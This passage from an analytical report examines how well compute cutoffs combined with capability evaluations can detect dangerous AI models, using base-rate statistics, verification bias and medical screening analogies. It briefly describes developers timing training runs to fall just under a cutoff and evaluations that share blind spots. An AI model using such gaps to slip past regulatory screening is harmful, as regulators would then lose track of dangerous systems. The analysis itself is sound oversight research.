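|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 72.0% | 0 | 72% | 9 models |
| 70% | 86% | 68.8% | 3.2 | 72% | 7 models |
| 50% | 82% | 65.6% | 6.4 | 72% | 5 models |
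| 30% | 78% | 62.4% | 9.6 | 72% | 3 models |
| 10% | 74% | 59.2% | 12.8 | 72% | 1 model |

The covariance rises down the table only because the evaluators would do worse on models below the compute cutoff, which they never see. The number of dangerous models found does not increase. Once the evaluators' success rate on models below the cutoff drops under 40%, perfecting the evaluation would find more dangerous models than perfecting the screen.

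A second route to evaluation also becomes less effective. At a success rate of 50%, evaluators would have to receive all ten dangerous models below the cutoff to find the five that take overall sensitivity past 80%. Treating a model as dangerous if either test is positive would find 45 of the 50 dangerous models, compared with 49 if evaluators did equally well on both sides of the cutoff. It would also wrongly label about 112 safe models as dangerous instead of 266, because evaluators raise fewer false alarms on small models.

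A regulator cannot tell from its own results which row of the table applies, because in every row the screen flags 135 models and 55 of them test positive. Testing every model twice might not settle the matter either. Dendukuri and Joseph show this with data from 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada who had two tests for a parasitic worm. The stool test was positive for 40 people and the blood test for 125. Those counts could mean that about a quarter of the group had the worm and the blood test gave many false positives, or that about three-quarters had it and the stool test missed most cases. The researchers therefore had to use outside knowledge of the tests' accuracy.

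Agreement between two tests can also be misleading. The two blood tests for sheep gave the same result for 95% of 1,197 animals. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* estimated their sensitivities at 70% and 80% when it assumed that all its tests were independent, but at about 17% each when it allowed for dependence. Two evaluations with the same blind spot could likewise both rate a dangerous model as safe.

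When the covariance is unknown, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation over its full possible range. To narrow that range for AI, evaluators would have to test some models below the cutoff and have a way to find out which of those are really dangerous.

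## How base rates change the meaning of a positive result

In the running example, the two-stage procedure classifies 55 models as dangerous, and 36 of them are, so its positive predictive value is 65%. That figure depends on how accurate the two tests are and how common dangerous models are in the population. If dangerous models were rarer, most positive results from the same tests could be false alarms.

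### Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem gives the predictive value from the base rate and the error rates of the two stages. In the earlier notation (D for dangerous, S for safe, F for flagged, E for a positive evaluation):

P(D | F and E) = P(D) × P(F and E | D) / [P(D) × P(F and E | D) + P(S) × P(F and E | S)]

Of all models, 3.6% are dangerous and test positive at both stages (0.05 × 0.72), and another 1.9% are safe but also test positive at both (0.95 × 0.02). Together, 5.5% of models test positive at both stages, and 65% of those are dangerous (3.6 / 5.5).

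The theorem is easier to use with odds, which compare the number of dangerous models with the number of safe ones. The odds before testing are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. If we write the theorem once for dangerous models and once for safe ones, then divide the first by the second, the denominators cancel:

odds after both stages = prior odds × [P(F | D) / P(F | S)] × [P(E | F and D) / P(E | F and S)]

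Each bracket is a likelihood ratio, the rate of positive results among dangerous models divided by the rate among safe ones. The screen flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a ratio of 8. Among flagged models, the evaluation is positive for 90% of dangerous ones and 20% of safe ones, a ratio of 4.5.

| Stage | Likelihood ratio | Dangerous to safe | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
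| Before testing | – | 50 to 950 | 5% |
| Flagged by the screen | 8 | 40 to 95 | 30% |
| Positive at both stages | 4.5 | 36 to 19 | 65% |

The second likelihood ratio has to be measured on models flagged by the compute screen, for the same reason as the second sensitivity. Suppose, as in the earlier example of conditional dependence, that evaluators would identify 82% of all dangerous models and wrongly flag 3.8% of all safe ones if they tested everything. Using only those figures, an analyst would calculate a ratio of about 22 and a final predictive value of 90%. The true value is still 65%, because the safe models that reach the evaluators are the ones they are most likely to mistake for dangerous.

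A negative evaluation also has a likelihood ratio. It occurs for 10% of flagged dangerous models and 80% of flagged safe ones, a ratio of one-eighth. This exactly cancels the screen's ratio of 8, so a flagged model that passes its evaluation has the same 5% chance (4 in 80) of being dangerous as a model picked at random before any testing. That is about four times the 1.2% risk for a model below the cutoff, which nobody evaluated. Evaluating flagged models is still useful, because a negative result lowers their risk from 30% to 5%.

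### The same tests with different base rates

In the table, the error rates of both stages stay fixed and only the number of dangerous models among the 1,000 changes. Fractions are averages over many repetitions.

| Base rate | Predictive value after the screen | Predictive value after both stages | Dangerous models missed | Misses as a share of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 0.28 of 1 | 0.03% |
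| 0.5% | 4% | 15% | 1.4 of 5 | 0.14% |
| 1% | 7% | 27% | 2.8 of 10 | 0.28% |
| 5% | 30% | 65% | 14 of 50 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 67% | 90% | 56 of 200 | 5.6% |

At a base rate of 0.5%, evaluators correctly identify an average of 3.6 dangerous models and wrongly flag about 20 safe ones. The likelihood ratios of the two stages multiply to 36, so a positive result at both stages is more likely right than wrong only if the base rate is above 2.7% (prior odds better than 1 to 36).

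In every row, the detection ceiling is 80% and the overall sensitivity is 72%, because neither depends on the number of dangerous models if the error rates stay fixed. In practice, better algorithms that make small models dangerous would both raise the base rate and lower the ceiling.

A regulator facing a low base rate could require more than one positive evaluation. The following figures optimistically assume that the extra rounds are as accurate as the first and that their errors are independent. At a base rate of 0.5%, a second positive result would raise the predictive value from 15% to 45%, and a third would raise it to 79%. Each extra round would also miss a tenth of the dangerous models that reach it, so overall sensitivity would drop from 72% to 65% and then to 58%.

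### Why predictive value does not measure misses

Positive predictive value covers only positive results, so missed dangerous models do not affect it. A regulator could therefore be right about almost every model it flags while missing nearly all the dangerous ones.

Suppose the regulator in the running example raises the compute cutoff until the screen flags only 10 of the 50 dangerous models and 10 of the 950 safe ones. With the same error rates as before, evaluators identify nine of the dangerous models and wrongly classify two of the safe ones as dangerous. The predictive value rises from 65% to 82%, but the procedure misses 41 dangerous models instead of 14.

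Misses can also look rare because dangerous models are rare. At a base rate of 0.5%, the procedure misses 28% of the dangerous models, but those misses are only 0.14% of all 1,000 models. Even a useless screen can produce a similarly reassuring figure. If a regulator chose models for evaluation by lottery, 99.5% of the models it left out would be safe, because 99.5% of all models are safe.

Overall accuracy is no better a measure. At that base rate, the two-stage procedure classifies 97.9% of models correctly, but a regulator who tested nothing and declared every model safe would be right 99.5% of the time.

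### Which models to count

The choice of population can change the base rate severalfold. In the running example, 5% of all models are dangerous, but 30% of flagged models are. An analyst who starts from 30% has already used the screen's result and should multiply the odds only by the evaluation's likelihood ratio of 4.5. Also multiplying by the screen's likelihood ratio of 8 would count the same evidence twice and give a predictive value of 94%.

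Fine-tuned copies make the population harder to define. Anyone can download an open model, train it a little further and publish it under a new name. Suppose people publish 1,000 copies of small, safe models, all of which stay safe and below the cutoff. If the regulator counts them, the base rate halves to 2.5%. The screen still flags the same 135 models, but its false-positive rate falls from 10% to 4.9%. Its likelihood ratio therefore roughly doubles, to 16.4, which makes the screen look twice as informative. The lower base rate cancels out the higher likelihood ratio, so the predictive value is still 65%.

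Copies of a large dangerous model would also make the procedure look better than it is. If developers publish 100 copies of a dangerous model that evaluators have already identified, and evaluators identify every copy, the procedure finds 136 of 150 dangerous models. Its sensitivity rises from 72% to 91% and its predictive value from 65% to 88%, but it still misses the same 14 models.

European law does not settle in advance which modified copies of a model count as separate models. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an article on a law blog, explains that a company may become the provider of a separate model if it significantly changes an existing model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Researchers usually count new training runs instead. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*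 (2025), from a research institute that keeps a large public database of models, treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training. It acknowledges that some such versions could be significant themselves and that a regulator might count each one separately.

### How many models are above the cutoffs

Calculating the real base rate requires knowing which models are dangerous. It is easier to estimate how many models exceed a compute cutoff, which is the number evaluators would have to test.

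In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, estimated that 50 to 100 models exceeded 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Epoch AI has identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the European cutoff, in a list that ends with mid-2025 releases. It thinks another 22 fell below that cutoff but cannot confidently rule them out.

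On these figures, the European cutoff would flag about a tenth of the models above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI considers only 156 of the 324 "notable", for example because they were highly cited, expensive to train or the best of their time. Almost all models above 10^25 FLOP are probably notable, so the cutoff would flag about a fifth of the notable ones. Neither fraction counts the many models below 10^23 FLOP.

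Many of the compute figures are rough because developers often do not publish them. Of the 33 models, Epoch AI gives high-precision estimates for nine and no number for eight. It inferred some of the others from benchmark scores. When it tested that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of a cutoff. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that the companies know the true figures and could publish them immediately.

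Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each cutoff. They projected the world's total AI compute and assumed 40% would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and the largest model's share. The table gives their median forecasts for the total released by the end of each year, with 90% ranges in brackets.

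| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI instead projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then estimated how many other models would come close to that size. Its median forecast is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. With slower or faster growth in AI, the 2027 figure could be anywhere from 10 to 80. The two forecasts agree fairly well for the end of 2026, but both rely on Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

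Both forecasts cover a different set of models from the one a regulator must deal with. Kumar and Manning note that the forecasts include models available only outside the EU and video generators that may not count as general-purpose. The forecasts leave out modified versions, which could increase the number of regulated models. The database also covers small models poorly, although this matters much less at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^23.

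The forecasts for the European cutoff have held up reasonably well so far. Kumar and Manning's method gives 23 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, when the database had 24. It gives 45 for the end of 2025, and the mid-2025 count was already between 33 and 55, depending on how many of the uncertain models exceed the cutoff. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the cutoff in the coming months.

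The forecasts may be too high at 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI lists only two models with estimates above that level, and one of those estimates is speculative, though some of the eight models without an estimate could also exceed it. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Developers may have found ways to improve their models that use less compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 broke with the pattern of ever larger training runs. If it had followed the pattern, its first training run would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. In a December 2026 LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that its recent frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less. A reply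 to the post notes that Anthropic's most powerful models could still be exceptions. California's 10^26 cutoff may therefore flag fewer of the most capable models than its drafters expected.

### What a growing number of flagged models does to the base rate

As a fixed cutoff flags more models, the base rate among them may fall, especially under the EU's relative standard of "high-impact capabilities".

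Kumar and Manning also forecast how many new models each year will use at least a tenth as much training compute as the largest run so far. Their median forecast stays between 14 and 16 from 2025 to 2028, while the total number of models above 10^25 FLOP grows from 45 to 165. If, as a very rough assumption, only these new models meet the standard, they would make up 31% of flagged models at the end of 2025 (14 of 45) but only 9% at the end of 2028 (15 of 165).

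With the running example's likelihood ratio of 4.5, the predictive value of a positive evaluation would drop from 67% to 31%. The evaluators would be just as good at their work, but they would have nearly four times as many models to examine, and most of their positive results would be wrong. A cutoff that rises with the largest training run would avoid this problem. Under a fixed standard of harm, however, it could cause the screen to miss more dangerous models, because a model that was dangerous in 2025 would still be dangerous in 2028 but might by then be below the cutoff.

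### Developers' risk ratings

The nearest thing to public evidence on how many large models are dangerous comes from their developers. OpenAI rates its models against two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic has used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. ASL-3 is meant for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon.

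Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Of the seven Claude models it released that year, it put four under ASL-3 and three under ASL-2, the level below. OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model the next month.

The share of models with a high rating depends heavily on which models we count. Four of Anthropic's seven releases in 2025 (57%) had a high rating. But Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes five Claude models, some of them from 2024, and only one of those five (20%) had ASL-3 protections. Both figures cover a single company's models, and neither can be used to estimate the base rate below the cutoff, where few developers publish such ratings.

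A high rating also doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it said it had not established whether the model had passed the capability threshold for ASL-3, but could no longer rule this out. OpenAI likewise had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its decision precautionary. Under such a policy, a developer gives a high rating to any model it cannot show to be safe, so some safe models will get high ratings. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, because wrongly leaving them off could do far more harm than adding them unnecessarily.

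If we knew the error rates of the ratings, we could correct for this by running the calculation backwards:

true share dangerous = (share rated high − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the running example, evaluators judge 55 of the 135 flagged models dangerous, or 41%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%, the formula gives the true share, 30%. Applying the same error rates to Anthropic's 57% would suggest that 53% of its 2025 models were dangerous. If the precautionary policy gave high ratings to half of safe models, the estimate would be 18%. Seven models are too few for either estimate to be reliable, and no one has measured the error rates.

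Combining ratings from several companies would add more models but might not improve the estimate. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, so their safety claims are hard to compare. One company might rate a model High when another would rate it lower. Successive models from one developer also share methods and often training data, so four high ratings in a row are not four independent findings.

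Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The list can show how many models the law covers, but most will be there because of their training compute. Using it as a count of dangerous models would treat the compute screen's result as proof of the danger it is meant to predict.

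## Evidence from medicine: two-stage testing and unexamined negatives

Health programmes have used the serial rule for decades, and their planners know that it misses some true cases. The planners' reasons for accepting this apply only partly to AI, and the programmes' records show how hard it is to measure how many cases are missed.

### Sleeping sickness

Sleeping sickness is a parasitic disease of Central and West Africa that is nearly always fatal without treatment. Mobile teams visit villages at risk and give everyone a quick blood test for signs of infection. If a person tests positive, technicians look for the parasite itself under a microscope.

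*Accuracy of Five Algorithms to Diagnose Gambiense Human African Trypanosomiasis* (Checchi, Chappuis and colleagues, 2011) modelled five versions of this procedure that Médecins Sans Frontières had used. It drew on earlier studies to estimate the blood test's sensitivity at 91.2% and its specificity at 97.4%. Individual microscope methods found the parasite in only 56% to 77% of infected people, but the programmes combined several. In the model, four of the five versions had an overall sensitivity of 85–90%, and four had a specificity of about 99.9% or higher.

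One programme in Southern Sudan later made its first stage stricter, referring people for further testing only if their blood still tested positive after a 16-fold dilution. Only about 60% of infected people who tested positive on the ordinary blood test would also test positive on the diluted one, and the programme's overall sensitivity was considerably lower than that of other programmes. Raising a compute cutoff similarly lowers the overall sensitivity of two-stage screening.

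Planners accept some missed cases because the infection is rare and the drugs can be dangerous. If 100 of 10,000 villagers are infected, the blood test flags 91 of them along with 257 healthy people. Treating everyone it flags would mean giving a potentially toxic drug to almost three healthy people for each infected one. *Measuring elimination of gambiense human African trypanosomiasis* (2025) reports that all current treatments may have substantial side effects, so doctors generally treat only confirmed cases. *The STROGHAT study protocol* (2025) describes a trial of a new drug, acoziborole, in people who have tested positive only on the blood test. If the drug proves safe enough, doctors could treat everyone the blood test flags without waiting for microscope confirmation, including infected people whom the microscope would miss.

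The programmes also give missed people another chance to be detected. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, teams return to affected villages every year until they have found no cases for three years running. If errors were independent from year to year, two rounds of the blood test would miss fewer than 1% of people who stayed infected. Repeating a compute screen would not catch a model it had missed, because a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP is always below a cutoff of 10^25. Some teams also felt for swollen neck glands in people whose blood test was negative, and sent those who had them for microscopy.

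For other neglected tropical diseases, health officials often test people to decide whether a whole district still needs treatment. In Gass's example of lymphatic filariasis, a worm infection, a typical survey tests 1,692 children, and treatment continues if more than 20 test positive. A test with 99% specificity would give about 17 positives even if no children were infected. If 0.5% were infected, well below the 2% at which treatment should continue, officials would have an 83% chance of mistakenly continuing treatment. The two-test combination in her example, with 99.85% specificity, would cut the expected false positives among uninfected children from 17 to two or three. Its sensitivity is only 76%, but officials can allow for that when they set the survey's cutoff. An AI regulator cannot correct for misses this way, because it has to identify the dangerous models, not just estimate how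 common they are.

### COVID-19

*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* simulates a rapid antigen test followed by PCR, a slower laboratory test for the virus's genetic material. It assumes a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97% for the antigen test, and 90% and 98% for PCR. If only people with a positive antigen test get a PCR test, and the two tests' errors are independent, the combined sensitivity is 63% and the combined specificity is 99.94%.

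Among 100,000 hospital patients, 20,000 of them infected, this procedure finds 12,600 infections and misses 7,400. The antigen test misses 6,000 of these infections, and PCR misses the other 1,400. In return, false positives fall from 2,400 with the antigen test alone to 48. Laboratories run 16,400 PCR tests instead of 100,000, and the average wait for a result drops from 24 hours to less than five.

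Scarce laboratory capacity is the main reason to accept so many misses. Somalia had so little that its health ministry considered following one antigen test with another instead. The paper warns, though, that missed patients can infect others, and it suggests rechecking negatives rather than positives at borders, where letting in an infected traveller is the greater worry. If 50 of 100,000 travellers are infected, rechecking positives with PCR finds 32 of the 50, with 60 false alarms. Rechecking negatives finds 48, but with 4,938 false alarms and nearly 97,000 PCR tests.

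### Cytomegalovirus in newborns

Cytomegalovirus is a common virus that can damage a baby's hearing and brain if it infects the baby before birth. Several American states test for it only in babies who fail their routine hearing screen. Hospitals already do the hearing screen, so using it as a first stage requires no extra measurement, much as a developer already knows its training compute.

Fowler, McCollister and colleagues (2017), in *A Targeted Approach for Congenital Cytomegalovirus Screening Within Newborn Hearing Screening*, measured what this approach misses by giving 99,945 newborns both the hearing screen and a test for the virus. The hearing screen flagged only 31 of the 443 infected babies, so the detection ceiling for infections is 7%. It flagged 20 of the 35 infected babies who had hearing loss in their first weeks, so the ceiling for early hearing loss caused by the virus is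 57%. Of the 15 it missed, six had at least moderate hearing loss.

For the second stage, *Dried Blood Spot PCR for Detection of Congenital Cytomegalovirus Infection and Disease* (Schleiss, Osterholm and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 93.1% for a saliva test. If the test works equally well on babies who fail the hearing screen, the two stages together find about 6.5% of infections and 53% of the early hearing loss.

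| | First test: sensitivity / specificity | Second test: sensitivity / specificity | Both positive: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping sickness (model) | 91.2% / 97.4% | 56–77% for single methods / 100% assumed | mostly 85–90% / mostly 99.9% or higher |
| COVID-19 (simulation) | 70% / 97% | 90% / 98% | 63% / 99.94% |
| Cytomegalovirus infection (calculated from two studies) | 7.0% / 99.1% | 93.1% / 99.9% | 6.5% / above 99.99% |

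*Comparison of Overall Sensitivity and Specificity across Different Newborn Screening Algorithms* gives a much higher figure, 79%, for a similar procedure. It gets this figure by multiplying the hearing tests' sensitivity for hearing loss by the virus tests' sensitivity for infection, which are sensitivities for two different conditions. In its hypothetical population of 500 infected babies, the procedure finds 118, which is 24% of the infected babies and 79% of the 150 babies assumed to have hearing loss. An AI regulator would make the same mistake by multiplying a cutoff's sensitivity for the most advanced models by an evaluation's sensitivity for dangerous ones.

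Fowler and colleagues list several reasons why American hospitals had not tested every baby for the virus. Doctors had no cheap, rapid test and no effective treatment, and could not predict which infected babies would be harmed. About 90% of infected babies have no signs at birth, and only 10–15% of those later lose hearing. Better tests and antiviral drugs have since weakened these reasons, and Ontario and Minnesota now screen all newborns.

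### Why the records show no missed cases

Unlike Fowler and colleagues, most programmes examine only people who test positive, so their records make the first test look better than it is. This error is called verification bias.

Suppose investigators in the running example establish the true status of all 135 flagged models but don't examine the other 865. They find 40 dangerous models. Another ten are below the cutoff, so the screen's true sensitivity is 40 out of 50, or 80%. An analyst who relies on the investigators' records doesn't know about those ten and calculates a sensitivity of 40 out of 40, or 100%.

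| | True value | Value if unexamined models count as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models below the cutoff | 10 | 0 |
| Safe models below the cutoff | 855 | 865 |
| Sensitivity of the screen | 80% | 100% |
| Specificity of the screen | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Base rate | 5% | 4% |
| Sensitivity of the whole procedure | 72% | 90% |

The calculation gives a sensitivity of 100% for any screen that flags at least one dangerous model. Even choosing 135 models by lottery would give 100%, as long as one of them was dangerous. Specificity hardly changes, because only ten of the 865 unflagged models are dangerous.

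Screening programmes sometimes learn of a few missed cases by other means. *Universal Newborn Screening for Congenital Cytomegalovirus Using Dried Blood Spot Specimens* (Tavakoli, Sack and colleagues, 2026) describes a year of screening in New York. Of 208,099 newborns, 276 tested positive on a dried blood spot and were confirmed to have been infected before birth. Doctors reported six more such infections that the screen had missed. These were usually found because the babies had symptoms or because their hospital tested babies in intensive care. Dividing 276 by 282 would give a sensitivity of 98%. But if New York's babies were infected at the 0.48% rate estimated for high-income countries, about 1,000 had the virus and the screen found only 28% of them. The true sensitivity is probably between these two figures. Tavakoli and colleagues do not calculate a sensitivity, and they think their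 count understates the real number of infections.

In an Ontario trial that screened newborns' blood and saliva for congenital cytomegalovirus, nobody reported a missed infection. Santander, Reuvers and colleagues (2026) nevertheless say in *Consented Universal Newborn Screening for Congenital Cytomegalovirus Infection* that they could not calculate either test's sensitivity, because they had not given the reference urine test to a sample of babies who screened negative. Incident reports could similarly mislead an AI regulator, since they would reveal only the dangerous small models that somebody had misused or happened to test.

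They could still compare the two screens. If the saliva test finds 9% more infected babies than the blood test, the ratio of their sensitivities is 1.09 regardless of how many babies both tests missed, because the unknown total cancels out. This was the Ontario result, though its margin of error included no difference. A regulator could similarly compare a compute cutoff with another criterion, such as number of users, by investigating every model that either one flags. This would show which criterion finds more dangerous models, but not how many both miss.

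Testing everyone, rather than only suspected cases, can find many more infections. Slovenia had relied on doctors to test babies with suspicious signs or a failed hearing screen, and recorded 0.09 infections per 1,000 births over 20 years. Eržen, Kovač and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Dried Blood Spot Screening for Congenital Cytomegalovirus*, tested 5,556 newborns regardless of symptoms and confirmed ten infections, or 1.8 per 1,000. All ten babies had passed the hearing screen, and no doctor had suspected the virus. Changes in awareness and reporting may explain part of the twentyfold difference, but the new figure is a minimum because babies with negative blood spots had no further test.

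### Examining a random sample

Investigators can estimate how many cases a screen misses by giving the reference test to a random sample of the negatives. Suppose they draw 100 of the 865 models below the cutoff and evaluate them perfectly. Each dangerous model they find then represents an estimated 8.65 dangerous models below the cutoff. The sample has to be random, because investigators who picked the most suspicious models would probably find more dangerous ones but could not scale up the result to all 865.

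The sample may well contain none of the ten dangerous models. The chance that a particular one falls outside the sample is 765/865. Given that it does, the chance that the next one does too is 764/864, and so on, so the chance of finding none is

(765/865) × (764/864) × … × (756/856) ≈ 29%

The table gives the possible results and what the investigators would conclude from each.

| Dangerous models in the sample | Chance | Estimated number below the cutoff | Estimated sensitivity of the screen |
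|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 9 | 82% |
| 2 | 23% | 17 | 70% |
| 3 | 8% | 26 | 61% |

Some unflagged models may be dangerous even if the sample contains none. If a share p of the unflagged models is dangerous, the chance that 100 random ones are all safe is about (1 − p)^100, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3%. This is an example of the statistical rule of three, by which the rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n after n negative results. Here that would be about 26 of the 865 unflagged models, or 24 after correcting for the sample being a sizeable part of the population. With 26 missed, the screen's sensitivity would be only 61%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten dangerous models among the 865, investigators would need to examine about 220, considerably more than the 135 that the screen flags.

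Imperfect evaluations make sampling much less informative. If evaluators identify half of the dangerous models below the cutoff and wrongly flag 2% of the safe ones, as assumed earlier, the chance that they identify no dangerous model in a sample of 100 rises from 29% to 55%. They would also wrongly flag about two safe models on average, so most positive results would be wrong. To check the evaluation, investigators would need a more accurate way to determine which sampled models are dangerous.

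### Bayesian estimates

When nobody can examine the negatives, statisticians sometimes use a Bayesian model to estimate how many cases the test missed. They start with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different values of the test's accuracy are before they see the data, and update it with the results they have. *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2014) applies this method to 5,727 people who had two stool tests for bowel cancer. Doctors further examined the 367 who tested positive on either test and found cancer or a large growth in 29 of them. The other 5,360 had no further examination.

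The estimated sensitivity of the two tests together depends heavily on the prior.

| Assumption about each test's sensitivity | Estimated combined sensitivity | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 52% | 3–99% |
| Could be as low as 10% | 40% | 17–83% |
| At least 50% for one test and 60% for the other, from expert opinion and earlier studies | 81% | 65–96% |
| At least 80% | 95% | 86–99% |

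With 29 known cases, a combined sensitivity of 40% implies about 43 missed cases, while 95% implies one or two. The data fit both figures, because the 5,360 negative results look the same either way. The estimated specificity is 94% under every assumption, since almost everyone tested was healthy. But knowing the specificity doesn't help much in estimating the sensitivity. In one simulation, two tests had true sensitivities of 90% and 95%, but a model given good information only about their specificities estimated both sensitivities at about 50%, with ranges covering nearly every possible value.

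The method of Liu and colleagues also assumes that the follow-up examination is never wrong and that the two screening tests' errors are either independent or positively related. Others have assumed complete independence, which makes the calculation simple. In the study by Schleiss and colleagues, saliva tests found 81 infected babies, blood tests found 74, and 68 babies tested positive on both. If the tests' errors were independent, saliva would find the same share of all infected babies as of those found by blood, 68 in 74. The total would then be 81 × 74/68, or about 88, and since the tests together found 87, they would have missed only one. Babies with very little virus could easily escape both tests, however, so the true number may be higher. (Covariance formulas can correct for such a link only if somebody knows its size.)

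For a compute screen, the estimated number of missed models would depend largely on the prior. An analyst who knows of 40 dangerous flagged models and assumes the screen's sensitivity is 95% will infer that about two dangerous models are below the cutoff, while one who assumes 50% will infer 40. Analysts can use this calculation to see how much a conclusion depends on its assumptions, but they have to examine some unflagged models to learn which assumption is closer to the truth.

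### How AI differs from disease

Medical researchers have far more subjects to study than AI evaluators do. Fowler and colleagues tested almost 100,000 babies, but because just 35 had early hearing loss, they could only estimate the hearing screen's sensitivity for it as between 39% and 74%. Epoch AI counted only hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP. Even if someone established the true status of all 1,000 models in the running example, catching 40 out of 50 would be compatible with a long-run sensitivity anywhere from 67% to 89%.

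Doctors also have reference standards, though imperfect ones. Checchi and colleagues cite studies that found signs of the sleeping-sickness parasite's DNA in 15% to 37% of people who had a suspicious blood test but no parasites visible under the microscope. Those studies could reveal possible misses because they used a different kind of test. AI evaluators have no agreed reference standard and lack such an independent check.

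Screening a baby's hearing does not change how well the baby hears, but a developer can respond to a compute cutoff by planning a training run to finish just below it. Sensitivity measured on models built before the cutoff was introduced may therefore overstate the screen's sensitivity for models built afterwards.

Base rates change in medicine too. In Minnesota, Schleiss and colleagues found that infections fell from 4.5 to 1.4 per 1,000 births during the COVID-19 pandemic, then rose to 3.0 in 2022. With AI, the base rate can rise within months as algorithms improve, while the screen's sensitivity falls. If another ten dangerous models appeared below the cutoff soon after investigators drew their sample, the number of such models would double to 20, but the estimate from the sample would stay the same.

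Tests for congenital cytomegalovirus have to take place within about three weeks of birth, because infections acquired after birth later look the same. In Ontario, only 39 of 150 babies referred for the confirming urine test had it in time. By contrast, the weights of an AI model, the numbers that training produces, do not change in storage. If developers keep copies, evaluators can retest a sample of old models years later with better methods and find out what they missed.

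## Records of released models: how many capable ones a cutoff catches

Nobody has established which released models are dangerous, so the true sensitivity of a real compute cutoff is unknown. But we have benchmark scores and rough compute figures for many models. We can use these to estimate what share of the models that reach a given level of general capability exceeded the European cutoff of 10^25 FLOP.

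### Counting capable models

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest how a regulator could decide which models match the most advanced ones. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They ran 33 language models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA Diamond (science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the scores that best captures the differences between models. With each benchmark score written as a fraction of 1, the result is

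capability score = 3.27G + 2.60M + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

where G is the model's score on GPQA Diamond, M its score on MMLU-Pro, L its score on MATH Level 5 and H its score on HumanEval.

This number accounts for 69% of the variation in the results. The regulator would choose a reference model, and any model that scored at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as an example. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reach that score. The table compares them with Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute.

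| Model | Capability score | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 3.11 | none | probably not |
| o1-preview | 2.79 | none | probably |
| o1-mini | 2.53 | none | probably not |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.10 | 1.6 × 10^25 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | 3.3 × 10^24 | no |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | 3.6 × 10^25 | yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.34 | none | assumed not |
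| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | 7.8 × 10^24 | no |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 3.8 × 10^25 | yes |

Epoch AI has no compute figure for o1, but puts it above the cutoff because OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. In the table, o1-preview counts as an early version of the same model. Epoch AI thinks the two "mini" models are too small to have passed the cutoff. It does not list Gemini 1.5 Flash among the models above 10^25, so counting it as below the cutoff is an assumption.

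Another 24 models score lower than GPT-4o. Three of them are above the cutoff: Mistral Large 2, Llama 3.1-405B and Claude 3 Opus. If "capable" means scoring at least as high as GPT-4o, the full count follows.

| | Capable | Less capable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 4 | 3 | 7 |
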